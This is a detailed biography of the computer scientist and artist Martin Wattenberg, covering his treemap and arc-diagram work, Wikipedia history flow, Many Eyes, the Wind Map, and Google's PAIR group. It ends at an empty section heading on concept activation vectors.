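# Martin Wattenberg: a professional biography, from data visualization to Google PAIR and Harvard

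## Mathematics training and early interactive graphics, to 2002

Martin Wattenberg (born 1970) is an American computer scientist and artist who trained as a mathematician. He is a professor at Harvard, where he leads a research lab with Fernanda Viégas, his collaborator since 2003. He also works part-time for PAIR (People + AI Research), a Google initiative that they founded. According to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he was research director at the financial website SmartMoney.com, then led a visualization lab at IBM with Viégas and co-founded the studio Flowing Media with her before joining Google.

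Wattenberg's earlier work was in data visualization, the practice of turning data into pictures, often interactive, so that people can see patterns in it. The later work concerns neural networks. A neural network is a program that computes outputs through layers of simple units, using many adjustable numbers set by training on examples. The numbers it computes internally while processing an input are its activations. Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes internally and why it gives the outputs it does.

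*Martin M. Wattenberg*, an honor-roll entry from the IT History Society, lists his degrees as an A.B. from Brown University (1991), an M.S. from Stanford (1992) and a Ph.D. in mathematics from Berkeley (1996). Charles Pugh supervised his doctoral thesis, "Generic families of dynamical systems on the circle".

A dynamical system is a rule that sends every point of a space to a next point, and mathematicians study what happens when they apply the rule repeatedly. In *Circle Mappings*, Lanford (1987) called continuous invertible maps of the circle to itself a particularly simple kind. One example is the rule "move a quarter turn" on a clock face, which returns every point to where it began after four steps. If the rule instead moves every point by a fraction of a turn that can't be written as a ratio of whole numbers, no point ever returns. If it moves some points a little further than others,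 a few starting points may repeat exactly while the rest drift toward them.

A property is generic when typical systems have it and the exceptions are negligible. (Formally, the systems with the property contain the intersection of countably many open, dense sets.) An exact quarter turn returns every point to its starting position after four steps, but this property is not generic because almost any small change to the rule destroys it. A family is a collection of rules linked by an adjustable parameter. A single rule picked at random will miss certain rare situations, but a family may have to pass through them as the parameter changes, just as a person dropped into a field probably won't land on the fence but a person walking across the field has to climb it.

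Wattenberg thought only about mathematics until his mid-20s, according to a 2009 profile in the Taipei Times. In the last year of his doctorate he became fascinated by the internet, and he moved to New York to look for work at a media company. He found a job at SmartMoney, a personal-finance magazine. Its website was a joint venture of the publishers Dow Jones and Hearst, as Wattenberg notes in *About Me*. He worked there from 1996 to 2002. According to the IT History Society, his first pieces included worksheets for financial decisions and illustrated explanations of subjects such as bond yield curves, which plot interest rates against the time until a bond is repaid.

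### The Map of the Market

The magazine's staff tried several ways to make complicated financial data understandable. In ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Jeff Heer, Martin Wattenberg, and Fernanda Viégas*, Wattenberg recalled that visualization was the one that took off. He and the magazine's reporters came to rely on an in-house chart of the stock market before readers saw it. SmartMoney.com launched the chart, the Map of the Market, on December 16, 1998.

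Wattenberg and Joon Yu, a designer at the site, described a map of 600 large U.S. companies in *Map of the Market*, their entry for the Prix Ars Electronica, a prize for digital art. The map is a treemap, a chart that fills a rectangle with smaller rectangles whose areas are proportional to the quantities shown. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had devised the technique to show the files on a hard drive. Each tile on the market map represented one company, and its area showed the company's total market value. A green tile meant that the share price had risen since the previous day's close, a red tile meant that it had fallen, and a dark tile meant that it had changed little. Companies in the same industry sat together, so a bad day for one industry appeared as a red patch.

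Area and color together also show how the market performed overall. If four firms are worth 50, 30, 15 and 5, and only the largest has gained, half the picture is green even though the other three firms have lost. A viewer too far away to make out any one company can still roughly judge the market's average performance, weighted by company size.

People disagreed about how useful the map was to professional traders. A reader named Matt praised it in *Map of the stock market* (2002), on the website of Edward Tufte, a prominent writer on statistical graphics. Tufte replied that areas are a poor way to show one-dimensional numbers, that the tiles had no labels, and that displaying the day's changes encourages people to give too much weight to the latest news. He also doubted that expert analysts would use the map at all.

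In the same discussion, Wattenberg replied with the example of a trader he had watched at work. She bought and sold large blocks of shares in small, carefully timed pieces so as not to move the price. She followed three computer screens, a television and an overhead board, and she generally gave one of the three screens to the map because it conveyed the "market weather" far faster than a table. He argued that traders like her rarely needed to compare two companies' values precisely, so the weakness of area as a measure did them little harm. The designers had left out labels deliberately. An early version had a ticker symbol in every tile, but they found that the text made the map harder to read quickly, and test users soon learned where the sectors and even many single companies were. Wattenberg was still not sure that leaving the labels out had been right, given the needs of first-time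 users.

One trader's experience is only anecdotal evidence, though Wattenberg described her as typical of the map's expert users. His reply answers the objection about area, at least for people in a hurry. It leaves the objection about recent news largely unanswered, because a chart of changes since yesterday's close doesn't show last year's.

The map stayed online for more than a decade and had many imitators. The design magazine *I.D.* gave Wattenberg's work a gold award for interactive design in 1999, and he won prizes for personal-finance journalism in 1998 and 1999.

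### Fitting the tiles together

A firm's market value fixes the area of its tile but not the shape, which is harder to choose. If the same four firms share a 10-by-10 square, the simplest layout cuts it into parallel strips, all 10 long, with widths of 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5. The ratios of length to width are then 2, 3.3, 6.7 and 20, and the smallest firm's strip is so thin that a reader can hardly see it or point to it with a mouse. Another layout gives the largest firm the left half of the square and divides the right half, which is 5 wide and 10 high, among the other three. The second firm takes a 5-by-6 block, and the last two sit side by side in the remaining 5-by-4 block, with widths of 3.75 and 1.25. The areas are the same, but the ratios are now 2, 1.2, 1.07 and 3.2.

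Shneiderman's original method, "slice-and-dice", divides the area into strips, alternating between vertical and horizontal at each level of grouping. For the Map of the Market, Wattenberg wrote a new algorithm, later known as the cluster treemap, that keeps the tiles close to square. He writes on his page about the map that several other people, including the Dutch researcher Jarke van Wijk, independently invented similar algorithms at about the same time.

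Squarer tiles have a drawback that appears only when the data change. Suppose the second and third firms have values of 23 and 22, and the layout always places the largest remaining firm first. If a slight change in price reverses their order, the two tiles swap places even though the market has barely changed. That is a serious fault for a reader who finds companies from memory on a map without labels.

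Shneiderman and Wattenberg measured the problem in *Ordered Treemap Layouts* (2001) and proposed a remedy. Their method starts from a list in a meaningful order, such as alphabetical order or a bond's date of maturity. It picks one item as a pivot and gives it a tile. Earlier items go into one region, and later items are split between two others so that the pivot's tile is as square as possible. The procedure repeats inside each region, so neighbors in the list end up near each other on the screen. One version uses the largest item as the pivot, and the other uses the middle item of the list, which stays the same when share prices change.

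To compare layouts they needed two numbers. The first was the average aspect ratio, meaning each tile's longer side divided by its shorter side, with 1 for a perfect square. The second was the average movement of the tiles between one update and the next. They described each tile by the coordinates of its corner, its width and its height, $(x, y, w, h)$, and took the ordinary distance between the old and new values:

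$$d = \sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(y_1-y_2)^2+(w_1-w_2)^2+(h_1-h_2)^2}$$

One simulation ran 100 trials, in each of which 20 items shared a 100-by-100-unit square and changed size at random over 100 steps. Another test measured only shape, using 535 companies from the Map of the Market.

| Layout | Keeps the given order | Aspect ratio, 20 items | Movement, 20 items | Aspect ratio, 535 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
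| Slice-and-dice | yes | 56.54 | 0.52 | 369.83 |
| Pivot, middle item | roughly | 3.47 | 3.06 | 19.30 |
| Pivot, largest item | roughly | 3.15 | 7.17 | 22.04 |
| Cluster (Map of the Market) | no | 1.72 | 11.00 | 3.74 |
| Squarified (van Wijk and colleagues) | no | 1.75 | 10.10 | 3.21 |

No layout is best on every measure. Strips hardly move and keep their order, but their shapes are very poor. The two methods with the best shapes, one of which is Wattenberg's own algorithm for the map, don't preserve the order and move items the most. The pivot layouts fall in between. Simulations with 512 items in a three-level hierarchy, and with a different spread of sizes, gave the same broad pattern.

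It is less clear how much the jumping troubled readers of the actual map. The simulated items typically grew or shrank by about 15 percent at each step, far more than most large companies' shares move in the 15 minutes between updates. The test on real companies used a single snapshot, so it did not measure movement. It did show that the compromise produced worse aspect ratios on real data, where the pivot layouts averaged around 20, partly because of a few extreme tiles.

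*Ordered and quantum treemaps* (Bederson, Shneiderman and Wattenberg, 2002), a journal article, developed the ordered layouts further and also covered image browsers. The experiments could not establish whether the trade-off between shape and stability was a law or only a feature of the algorithms known at the time. The 2001 paper suggested looking for a theorem that would make the trade-off precise, a suggestion that may reflect Wattenberg's doctorate in dynamical systems.

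### Arc diagrams and *The Shape of Song*

Treemaps suit data organized in nested groups. Music, text and computer code are sequences, and their structure lies largely in repetition. *Arc Diagrams* (Wattenberg, 2002) introduced a way to draw that structure.

When the sequence 123a123 is laid out along a line from 0 to 7, the first 123 covers 0 to 3 and the second covers 4 to 7. The program joins the two with a translucent arch whose outer edge runs from 0 to 7 and whose inner edge runs from 3 to 4. The arch is as thick as the repeated passage is long, and it rises higher the further apart the two copies are. The shorter match, 12 with 12, gets no separate arch because it lies inside a longer one.

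When a passage occurs many times, the program links each occurrence only to the next one. This is its main advantage over the dotplot, an older method that draws a grid and blackens the cell in row *i* and column *j* whenever symbols *i* and *j* match. A passage that occurs ten times produces a hundred marks in a dotplot but only nine arches in an arc diagram.

Wattenberg used a separate rule for patterns that repeat immediately. In 10101010, the longest non-overlapping match is 1010 followed by 1010, so a program that connected only the longest matches would draw one big arch, suggesting a piece in two halves. Wattenberg's rule treats the sequence as four copies of 10, so his program draws three small arches in a row. In long sequences built from few symbols, short repeats occur by chance and obscure the other matches, so the program can filter out matches below a chosen length.

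For music, Wattenberg treated passages as matching if they had the same series of pitches, counting only the top note of each chord. Even with this crude rule, his diagram of a Minuet in G Major, which he credited to Bach, divides into two parts, each a long passage played twice. This is the classic minuet form, which musicians write as AABB. Thin arches between the halves mark small phrases that the A and B passages share, which aren't visible in the AABB notation. The diagram of Beethoven's *Für Elise* shows the opening passage returning at growing intervals, with a long stretch without it in the second half.

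These are illustrations, and the paper reports no test with readers. The method also detects only exact repeats. Wattenberg pointed out that fugues and DNA would need a looser definition of a match, because a fugue's theme returns at another pitch or upside down, and mutations break up long repeats in DNA.

Wattenberg first presented the technique to the public as art, in *The Shape of Song* (2001) on the net-art site Turbulence. Visitors could draw the form of any composition they found on the web in the MIDI format, which stores notes instead of recorded sound. The Electronic Literature Organization's *The method behind The Shape of Song* explains that the software analyzed each instrument's track separately because each tends to have its own pattern of repeats. Wattenberg also sold the diagrams as prints.

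### *Idea Line* and *Apartment*

Wattenberg later told the Taipei Times that people in science and business want a visualization to be like a telescope with clear glass, whereas the art lies in pointing the telescope at the right data. His subject in *Idea Line*, which the Whitney Museum of American Art in New York commissioned for its website in 2001, was internet art. The piece is a timeline drawn as a fan of glowing threads, one for each kind of artwork or technology, and each thread is brighter in years with more works. Wattenberg explained in *A Net Art Idea Line* that almost a hundred artists had answered an open call for entries and that the makers then added well-known works the call had missed. The brightness therefore depends partly on who replied, and on a limit of five works per artist.

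Wattenberg made *Apartment* with the artist Marek Walczak, with programming by Jonathan Feinberg, in several versions from 2000 to 2004. A visitor types, and the software arranges the words into the rooms of a floor plan according to their meaning. In the version at the Whitney Museum in 2001, the plan then became a three-dimensional dwelling on the wall. On its *Apartment* page, the museum traces the idea to the memory palace, a technique in which orators placed the themes of a speech in the rooms of an imagined villa and mentally walked through them while speaking. The museum describes the sorting of words as semantic analysis. Feinberg explained in a comment on the programmer Ned Batchelder's blog that Wattenberg wrote the program that draws the blueprint, and that he and his wife assigned thousands of words to their rooms themselves.

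## IBM, Many Eyes and the partnership with Fernanda Viégas, 2002–2010

Wattenberg left SmartMoney in 2002 for IBM Research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A year later, Technology Review (2003) named him to the TR100, its list of 100 innovators under 35. The magazine listed him under IBM but praised his earlier work, including the Map of the Market, his art at the Whitney, and visual software for teaching calculus that he had co-written by the end of his first high school calculus class (Innovators Under 35, *Martin Wattenberg*).

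Wattenberg began working with Fernanda Viégas in 2003. Viégas, who comes from Brazil, had studied graphic design and art history at the University of Kansas and was then a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab, where she visualized online social life. Her early system Chat Circles was a graphical chat room where people followed the conversations near them on the screen. She also visualized chat histories and email archives. According to Interalia Magazine's *Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg*, her interest in the stories people told about those archives led her to visualize other personal, emotionally charged data. She finished her Ph.D. and joined IBM in 2005.

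Harvard SEAS's later announcement of their appointments, *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty*, describes Viégas's initial training as design and Wattenberg's as mathematics and computer science. However, he had already exhibited art, and she had built software. In *Baby Names, Visualization, and Social Data Analysis* (2005), Wattenberg thanked her for introducing him to many of the social aspects of visualization, which became the main subject of their work at IBM.

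At IBM, Wattenberg and Viégas worked in the Visual Communication Lab, a small group that Wattenberg founded and managed. He writes in his own biography that he ran it from 2005 to 2010, while other accounts date its founding to 2004.

### History flow

Their first joint subject was Wikipedia, which in 2003 was two years old and had more than 100,000 articles that anyone could change. It was not obvious why such an open encyclopedia worked. The site kept every past version of every article, so the evidence was public but very hard to read. By August 2003 the article on Microsoft had 198 versions, totaling 6.2 megabytes of text. Wikipedia's comparison page showed only two versions at once, and a single changed comma could make it mark a long paragraph as deleted.

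Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave explained their alternative with three imaginary authors in *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations*, a paper for the 2004 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. Mary writes the first version of an article. The program draws it as a thin vertical line in Mary's color, and the line's length represents the length of the text. Suzanne then adds a passage at the end, so the second line, to the right of the first, is longer and has her color at the bottom. In the third version Andrew deletes part of Mary's text and puts a short passage of his own between hers and Suzanne's.

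The colored lines show who wrote what. To show what survived, the program compares consecutive versions sentence by sentence and draws a shaded band from each surviving passage to its copy in the next version. A paragraph that nobody changes becomes a continuous stripe across the picture. The stripe for Mary's text stops where it was deleted, and Andrew's addition starts a new stripe partway across.

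When a vandal empties an article, the line for that version shrinks to almost nothing and all the stripes break off, leaving a black gap until someone restores the text. An edit war, in which two sides keep undoing each other's changes, makes the stripes zigzag, because the text below the disputed paragraph moves down when one side restores the paragraph and back up when the other deletes it. The article on chocolate had a striking zigzag where two users disagreed about whether a kind of chocolate sculpture called "coulage" existed. They reversed each other's edits through 12 consecutive versions before the paragraph disappeared for good.

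The program could also space the versions by date instead of evenly. Several deletions appear as black gashes in the evenly spaced picture of the article on abortion, but they vanish when the versions are spaced by date because they lasted too short a time to show. The researchers saw the same thing in almost every vandalized article they examined.

They had looked at more than 70 article histories by hand. To check their impression on a larger scale, they queried a May 2003 copy of Wikipedia's database, which held 130,596 articles with an average of 5.7 versions each. No program could recognize vandalism in general, so they counted "mass deletions", which they defined as versions at least 90 percent smaller than the article's previous maximum size, excluding redirects to other pages and edits by administrators. Some of these were well-meant, so they also picked out the 47 in which the remaining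 text contained a particular obscenity, and judged all of them malicious.

| Type of version | Number | Mean time on the site | Median time on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| All versions of articles | 618,502 | 22.3 days | 90.4 minutes |
| Mass deletions | 3,574 | 7.7 days | 2.8 minutes |
| Mass deletions with the obscenity | 47 | 1.8 days | 1.7 minutes |

Half of the mass deletions lasted less than three minutes, about a thirtieth of the median for all versions. The mean was more than a week because a minority lasted much longer. These times appear to be measured only until the next edit, whether or not that edit repaired the damage.

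A more serious limit is that an empty page is about the easiest kind of damage to notice. This method would miss a plausible but false date, because it hardly changes an article's length. The figures support the claim that Wikipedia's editors quickly fixed blatant vandalism in 2003, but provide little evidence about errors that look like ordinary text.

Viégas and colleagues found no sign that articles stabilized with age. The 273 articles with more than 100 versions kept growing on average, although the first author's text tended to outlast later additions. Anonymous contributors wrote about 31 percent of all versions, and the researchers saw no clear connection between anonymity and vandalism. They suggested, but didn't test, that Wikipedia worked because it made its members watch and talk to each other. They cited the alerts editors could receive when a chosen article changed, the separate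 pages for arguments, and the shared goal of a neutral point of view.

On his *History Flow* page, Wattenberg describes the paper as the first computer science publication to analyze Wikipedia. He adds that his own lab and researchers at PARC, a research center in California, later replicated the finding about vandalism, and that Wikipedia's dynamics have since become more complex.

### NameVoyager and social data analysis

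Members of the public used NameVoyager to explore data visually, as researchers had done with history flow. Wattenberg launched the chart on the web in February 2005 to promote *The Baby Name Wizard*, a book by his wife, Laura Wattenberg. She had prepared the data from the U.S. Social Security Administration's lists of the 1,000 most popular boys' and girls' names in each decade since 1900, about 6,000 names in all.

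Each name is a stripe running from 1900 to the present, and its thickness shows how many babies per million received the name at each date. The stripes are stacked, pink for girls and blue for boys, with the currently popular names darkest. When a visitor types a letter, the chart immediately shows only the names that begin with it. Typing O shows names that were popular at both ends of the twentieth century and rare in the middle. Typing LAT shows a cluster from the 1970s, including LaToya, LaTanya and LaTisha, that reflects a trend among African Americans. Filtering by first letters works better than one might expect because names that sound alike often rise and fall together.

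The chart had more than 500,000 visits in its first two weeks, many from people with no interest in babies. Wattenberg read the comments they left on blogs and forums to find out why. In one exchange, someone challenged the others to find a name that was popular around 1900, went out of style and came back. Another reader offered Grace, which ranked 18th in the 1900s and 13th in 2003 but had fallen into the 200s and 300s in between. A third added Porter and Caroline and set new puzzles, such as which letter had declined most steadily.

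Wattenberg called this social data analysis, in which people explore and discuss data together through shared visualizations. Conversation gave them a reason to keep looking, and each person built on what the others had found. He compared the visitors to the four types of online game player that the researcher Richard Bartle had described. Bartle's "killers", who enjoy causing distress, corresponded to people who searched the chart for names to mock.

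He suggested that several features might encourage this behavior. Everyone knows roughly what an Ethel or a Heather is like, but each person has an obvious place to start, their own name. The large typing box and smooth animation let someone looking over the user's shoulder follow along. People could also easily direct others to what they had found, because typing a few letters reproduces any view.

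Wattenberg made clear that these were hypotheses. He noted that only the most enthusiastic visitors write comments, so the comments were not a scientific sample. He also had no version of the chart without the social features to compare it with. The paper gives good evidence that some people analyzed the data together, but much weaker evidence that this made the chart popular.

NameVoyager eventually shut down, and Martin and Laura Wattenberg released an updated version. FlowingData's *NameGrapher to explore past baby name trends* (2022) welcomed its return, describing the original as one of the first visualizations its writer had ever seen.

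### Many Eyes

On his page *Name Voyager*, Wattenberg says the activity around the chart was one inspiration for his research on the social side of visualization. The next step was sense.us, a site built for discussion from the start, which Heer, Viégas and Wattenberg presented in *Voyagers and Voyeurs* (2007). People could comment on charts of U.S. census data, draw on them and share particular views. In user studies, participants went through cycles of making observations and proposing hypotheses to explain them. But sense.us ran on a company's internal network, offered only six visualizations and didn't let users add their own data.

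Many Eyes, which the lab opened to the public on January 23, 2007, let anyone do so. EagerEyes' *Swivel vs. Many Eyes*, an outside comparison of two such sites, reported that the lab had five people, who did not work on the site full-time. Wattenberg and Viégas described their aim as "to scale the audience, not the data", a phrase that Jacobs (2007) quoted on a blog for data specialists. Other visualization researchers usually tried to handle ever larger databases.

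*Many Eyes* (Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2007) explains how the site turned a table into a chart. Suppose a user has a spreadsheet of basketball players with columns for name, position and salary. The user pastes it into a web form, the software guesses which columns hold text and which hold numbers, and the user picks one of more than a dozen chart types. Each type requires certain columns. A scatterplot needs two columns of numbers, while a treemap needs text columns for the groups and numbers for the size and color of the tiles. The software matches the table to these requirements and prompts the user to choose where more than one column would fit.

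Even with this simple table, if the user labels a bar chart by position instead of by player, the software has to decide how to combine the salaries of all the guards into one bar. Test users usually expected an average in a bar chart, but they expected a total in a pie chart and no combining in a scatterplot. The designers therefore gave different charts different default rules.

Every finished chart had its own web address and discussion page. Commenters could attach a snapshot of the exact view they were discussing, and clicking the snapshot returned the live chart to that view. This generalized what NameVoyager's visitors had done by telling each other which letters to type. A button also produced code for adding a picture of the chart, with a link back to it, to a blog post.

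Because the site was open to everyone, its designers had to make some awkward choices. They required people to register before uploading anything, both to discourage frivolous or malicious data and to have users accept legal terms, although this put some people off. They also barred users from editing a data set after uploading it, since a correction could invalidate charts and comments others had based on it. As a result, people who found mistakes uploaded one corrected copy after another. The designers kept to plain tables because most people understood them. When they asked a professor who taught introductory statistics whether the site should accept XML, a common format for structured data, she didn't know what it was.

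In its first two months the site had about 100,000 visits and 1,463 registered users, who uploaded roughly 2,100 data sets, made 1,700 visualizations and left about 450 comments. Sixty-three percent of uploaders named a source, which surprised the researchers because the site didn't require one. That still left many data sets of unknown origin, and the researchers expected quality control to become more important as the collection grew. Discussion could help, and some charts quickly exposed errors in data from respected government institutions.

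The four most popular chart types were all unusual: bubble charts (15 percent), network diagrams (12 percent), tag clouds (11 percent) and treemaps (10 percent). Pie charts made up only 1 percent. The researchers pointed out that people who wanted a bar chart could easily make one elsewhere, so these figures don't necessarily show an appetite for complex graphics.

The evidence that people used the site socially is mixed. Only 113 registered users had written a comment, and there was about one comment for every four visualizations. About 90 percent of the comments were on visualizations rather than data sets, and the researchers thought this might mean that pictures stimulate conversation. Another possible reason is that many visitors followed links straight to a visualization and never saw the data page. These counts also leave out discussion on other sites. One user made a network of names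 that occur together in the Bible and linked to it from a blog. The post spread, and some of its readers uploaded their own biblical data and posted the results on other blogs.

The New York Times later used the Many Eyes technology for its own visualization lab. IBM closed Many Eyes in 2015. On his page *Many Eyes*, Wattenberg writes that its ideas live on in many other visualization products.

### The word tree

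The lab also used Many Eyes to try new kinds of chart on the public. The site's first chart for ordinary text was the tag cloud, which prints frequent words in larger type. Users' comments suggested that they often wanted to know how a word was used as well as how often. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrated the difference in *The Word Tree, an Interactive Visual Concordance* (2008) with James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. "His" occurs 1,744 times and "her" only 316, but the words that most often follow them are more revealing: "soul" after "his" and "eyes" after "her".

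A word tree starts from a word or phrase and shows everything that follows it in the text, merging the passages for as long as they agree. Shakespeare's *Romeo and Juliet* provides an example with three passages:

- If love be rough with you, be rough with love
- If love be blind, love cannot hit the mark
- If love be blind, it best agrees with night

A search for "if love" produces a single branch, "be", because all three passages continue that way. That branch splits into "rough" and "blind", and the "blind" branch splits again after the comma. Type size grows with the square root of the number of occurrences, so "blind", which occurs twice, is about 1.4 times as large as "rough". Clicking on "blind" narrows the tree to "if love be blind", and another kind of click shows every use of "blind" in the play.

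Computer scientists had long used this structure, the suffix tree, inside programs that search text. Wattenberg and Viégas adapted it for people to read, which meant leaving out some branches. In the King James Bible, "the" occurs 64,028 times and is followed by 3,604 different words. The most common, "Lord", accounts for 11 percent, but the second, "son", for only 2.3 percent. The program shows only branches with at least 1 percent of the total, so a reader can see the main patterns but not the rare words or the true proportions.

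Users made 658 word trees in about half a year. Some were just trying out the tool, but one blogger used a tree to check titles he had written for stories in the Bible. Most of his titles that began "Jesus warns" continued with "against" or "about", and the tree showed one that continued with "of". As with NameVoyager, the evidence comes from people who chose to write about their experience, and the paper includes no controlled comparison with an ordinary search tool.

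Two papers from Wattenberg's IBM years won test-of-time awards from IEEE VIS, the main academic conference on visualization. According to IEEE VIS's *Test-of-Time Awards*, the Many Eyes paper received the ten-year award in information visualization in 2017. *Parallel Tag Clouds* (2009), which Viégas and Wattenberg wrote with Christopher Collins, received the ten-year award in visual analytics in 2019. It introduced a way to compare the vocabulary of different parts of a text collection and, according to the award citation, has been used in fields as distant as financial engineering. The 2001 paper on ordered treemaps, which predates Wattenberg's move to IBM, won a twenty-year award in 2021. The papers on NameVoyager and the word tree are not on the list, and the history flow paper appeared at a different conference.

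### Fleshmap and Flowing Media

Wattenberg continued to make art at IBM. With Marek Walczak, his partner on *Apartment*, he produced *Thinking Machine* (2004–2008), a chess program that displays its calculations as it plays against the viewer. With Viégas he made *Fleshmap* (2008–2009), a series about the human body and sensuality. One piece, *Touch*, gives a collective picture of the body's erogenous zones, and another, *Listen*, charts the language song lyrics use for the body.

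In April 2010 Wattenberg and Viégas left IBM and founded Flowing Media in Cambridge. Tunkelang (2010), in *Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg Start a New Company*, passed on their request to hear from anyone with interesting data who wanted help "bringing it to life". FlowingData's *Viegas/Wattenberg announce visualization startup* (2010) described the company as a consultancy for visualization aimed at consumers and mass audiences. It was still a two-person business in June, when the founders spoke to the fellows of hackNY (2010) in New York about leaving a large company for a small one. In August they joined Google as co-leaders of a data visualization group called "Big Picture".

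## Google, the Wind Map and the founding of PAIR, 2010–2021

Wattenberg and Viégas led the Big Picture group from August 2010. The group worked at Google's office in Cambridge and became part of Google Brain, the company's neural network research team. Much of its early work went into Google's own products. Google's *Big Picture Group* lists a map of videos trending across the United States on YouTube and a diagram in Google Analytics that shows website owners how visitors move through their sites. For the social network Google+, the group built Ripples, which showed how a public post spread as people reshared it. Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues called it a "native" visualization in *Google+ Ripples* because users could open it directly from the post.

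The group designed the box that appears in Google Search when someone types a query such as "define mellifluous". The box first shows a basic definition, then expands to show charts of the word's origin and its use over time. On his page *Google Product Visualizations*, Wattenberg writes that the team tested the design with video recording and eye tracking, and that the final charts are far plainer than the early prototypes. He learned from the project how much restraint matters in a product with so many users.

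The group also added a table to Google Translate for people translating a word into a language they don't know. An English speaker who looks up "bank" in Spanish might get both "banco" and "orilla". The table translates each candidate back into English, so the user can see that "banco" also means "bench" and "orilla" also means "shore". Many users had been doing this by hand.

In public, the pair gave advice that seems to contradict this. At a Google meeting for computer science faculty in July 2012, they warned against "dumbing down" data, because people enjoy complexity if the designer handles it well, as Johnson reported in *Big Pictures with Big Messages* (2012). They added that people like to find their own world in a picture, which they called the "I can see my house from here" feature. The advice probably differs because the audiences do. Someone who looks up a word wants an answer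 and didn't ask for a chart, whereas visitors to the wind map, the pair's own example, had come to look at it.

### The Wind Map

The Wind Map (2012) was a personal art project, separate from the pair's work at Google. It shows the wind crossing the United States as fine, pale, moving lines on a dark background. The data come from the National Digital Forecast Database, a public service of the National Weather Service, which revises its forecasts hourly. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *National Weather Service Wind Forecast*, the database gives the expected wind speed and direction 10 meters above the ground at points on a grid.

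A simple chart of such data has an arrow at each grid point, and the reader has to imagine how the arrows join up. Moving trails make these connections visible. The program scatters particles over the map and estimates the wind at each particle's position from nearby grid points. It moves the particle a short way downwind, further where the wind is stronger, and draws a line behind it that gradually fades. If a west wind blows at 10 miles per hour at one grid point and 20 at the next, a particle halfway between them moves as if the wind there were 15. After many steps, the trails show how the wind bends and swirls.

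The idea of showing motion with comet-like trails goes back to the astronomer Edmond Halley in 1686, and several scientists had described computer versions before 2012. Wattenberg and Viégas designed theirs to be dense but easy to read, and to make strong winds stand out.

The Wind Map shows forecasts rather than measurements, so Harvard SEAS's description of it as a display of real-time wind speeds is not quite right. Takahashi (2016), in *Data Visualization, Loops, and the Taming of Big Data*, pointed out that the map is an animated loop, not a direct feed, and that its data change only once an hour.

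Johnson reported that the map attracted sailors, surfers and firefighters, and that bird watchers used it to follow migrations. A University of Michigan-Flint library guide reproduces the site's text, which includes a request not to use the map to fly a plane, sail a boat or fight wildfires.

Professional meteorologists also used the Wind Map. Viégas told Harvard SEAS about one who had looked at this kind of data every day for 25 years but understood some differences in wind patterns better only after seeing the map. The story is secondhand and comes from one of the map's makers, but given the meteorologist's experience, whatever he learned probably came from the way the map presented the data.

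The designers gave the Wind Map to the Museum of Modern Art (MoMA) in New York, which included it in its 2013 exhibition *Applied Design*, according to MoMA's *Watching the Wind* (2013). The museum showed it again in *Never Alone* (2022–2023), an exhibition of video games and other interactive design, and in *Pirouette: Turning Points in Design*, which ran from January 26 to November 15, 2025. MoMA's *Pirouette* (2024), the exhibition's checklist, includes the Wind Map and two of the designers' history flow prints, which show the Wikipedia articles on abortion and chocolate. The exhibition also included the Post-it Note, the Macintosh and the Google Maps pin.

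Harvard SEAS, Wattenberg's employer, calls the Wind Map the first website that MoMA acquired, and Wattenberg's page *Art* calls it the first web artwork in the museum's permanent collection. MoMA's own page, *Wind Map*, doesn't mention either distinction. The museum's first digital work was an interactive print from 1997 by the artist Peter Halley, which visitors used at a kiosk, according to MoMA's *Exploding Cell*. The narrower claim about websites is plausible, and the museum's object numbers fit it if they reflect the year of acquisition. The Wind Map's number ends in 2012, while the number for *We Feel Fine*, an older website that collected statements of feeling from blogs, ends in 2015.

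### Pictures of neural networks

In the mid-2010s the group began to make visualizations for people who build neural networks. Many of them used TensorFlow, Google's software for building these networks, in which a program defines a dataflow graph. Each node is an operation, and the lines between nodes carry numbers from one operation to the next. To compute WX + B, for example, one node multiplies the input X by the weight W and passes the result to another node, which adds B.

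A real network can have thousands of nodes with many connections, which an ordinary layout program draws as a tangle. *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow* (Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team's TensorFlow Graph Visualizer makes such networks easier to read. It removes much of the clutter by moving less important nodes out of the main diagram. It then groups the remaining operations by their names in the source code, so "layer1/multiply" and "layer1/add" both go into a box labeled "layer1", and bundles the lines that run between the same two boxes. A viewer starts with a few boxes and can open any of them to see the operations inside. If the programmer chose names carelessly, the overview is poor.

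Kanit Wongsuphasawat, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, did this work as an intern at Google, according to the Allen School's *Ph.D. student Kanit Wongsuphasawat earns Best Paper Award at IEEE VAST* (2017). Wattenberg and Viégas were among the paper's nine authors. IEEE VIS's *Best Paper Awards* (2017) lists the paper as that year's winner at VAST, the conference's visual analytics branch.

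The visualizer shows how a programmer has arranged a network, but not what the network has learned. Other tools from the group came closer to showing what a network learns. TensorFlow Playground lets anyone train a small neural network in a web browser and watch it change. The Embedding Projector displays embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent items such as words or images, as points in a space that people can explore. The group also visualized the inside of Google's multilingual translation network and found hints of an "interlingua", a shared representation for sentences with the same meaning in different languages.

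### People + AI Research

Wattenberg and Viégas announced PAIR on July 10, 2017. It absorbed the Big Picture group, and 9to5Google reported that it started with 12 full-time staff within Google Brain. Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) wrote in *PAIR* that the group's purpose was to study and redesign the ways people interact with AI systems. They named three audiences: engineers, who needed better tools and teaching materials for building and understanding machine learning systems; professionals such as doctors, farmers and musicians, who might use AI to support their work; and everyday users, for whom PAIR would try to make the technology inclusive and find new uses for it.

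They suggested treating AI as a material to design with and compared it to computer graphics, which had led to new kinds of interfaces as well as better pictures. PAIR also planned to support outside research and began with two visiting professors, Brendan Meade of Harvard and Hal Abelson of MIT.

PAIR's first release was Facets, two free visualization tools for examining the data that engineers use to train AI systems. Wattenberg and Viégas argued that machine learning engineers have to debug their data as well as their code. For instance, if most of the photographs of one animal in a training set have snow in the background, a network may learn to recognize snow instead of the animal, and reading the code will not reveal the mistake.

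The pair led PAIR until they moved to Harvard, and planned to go on giving it strategic direction from there.

### Concept activation vectors

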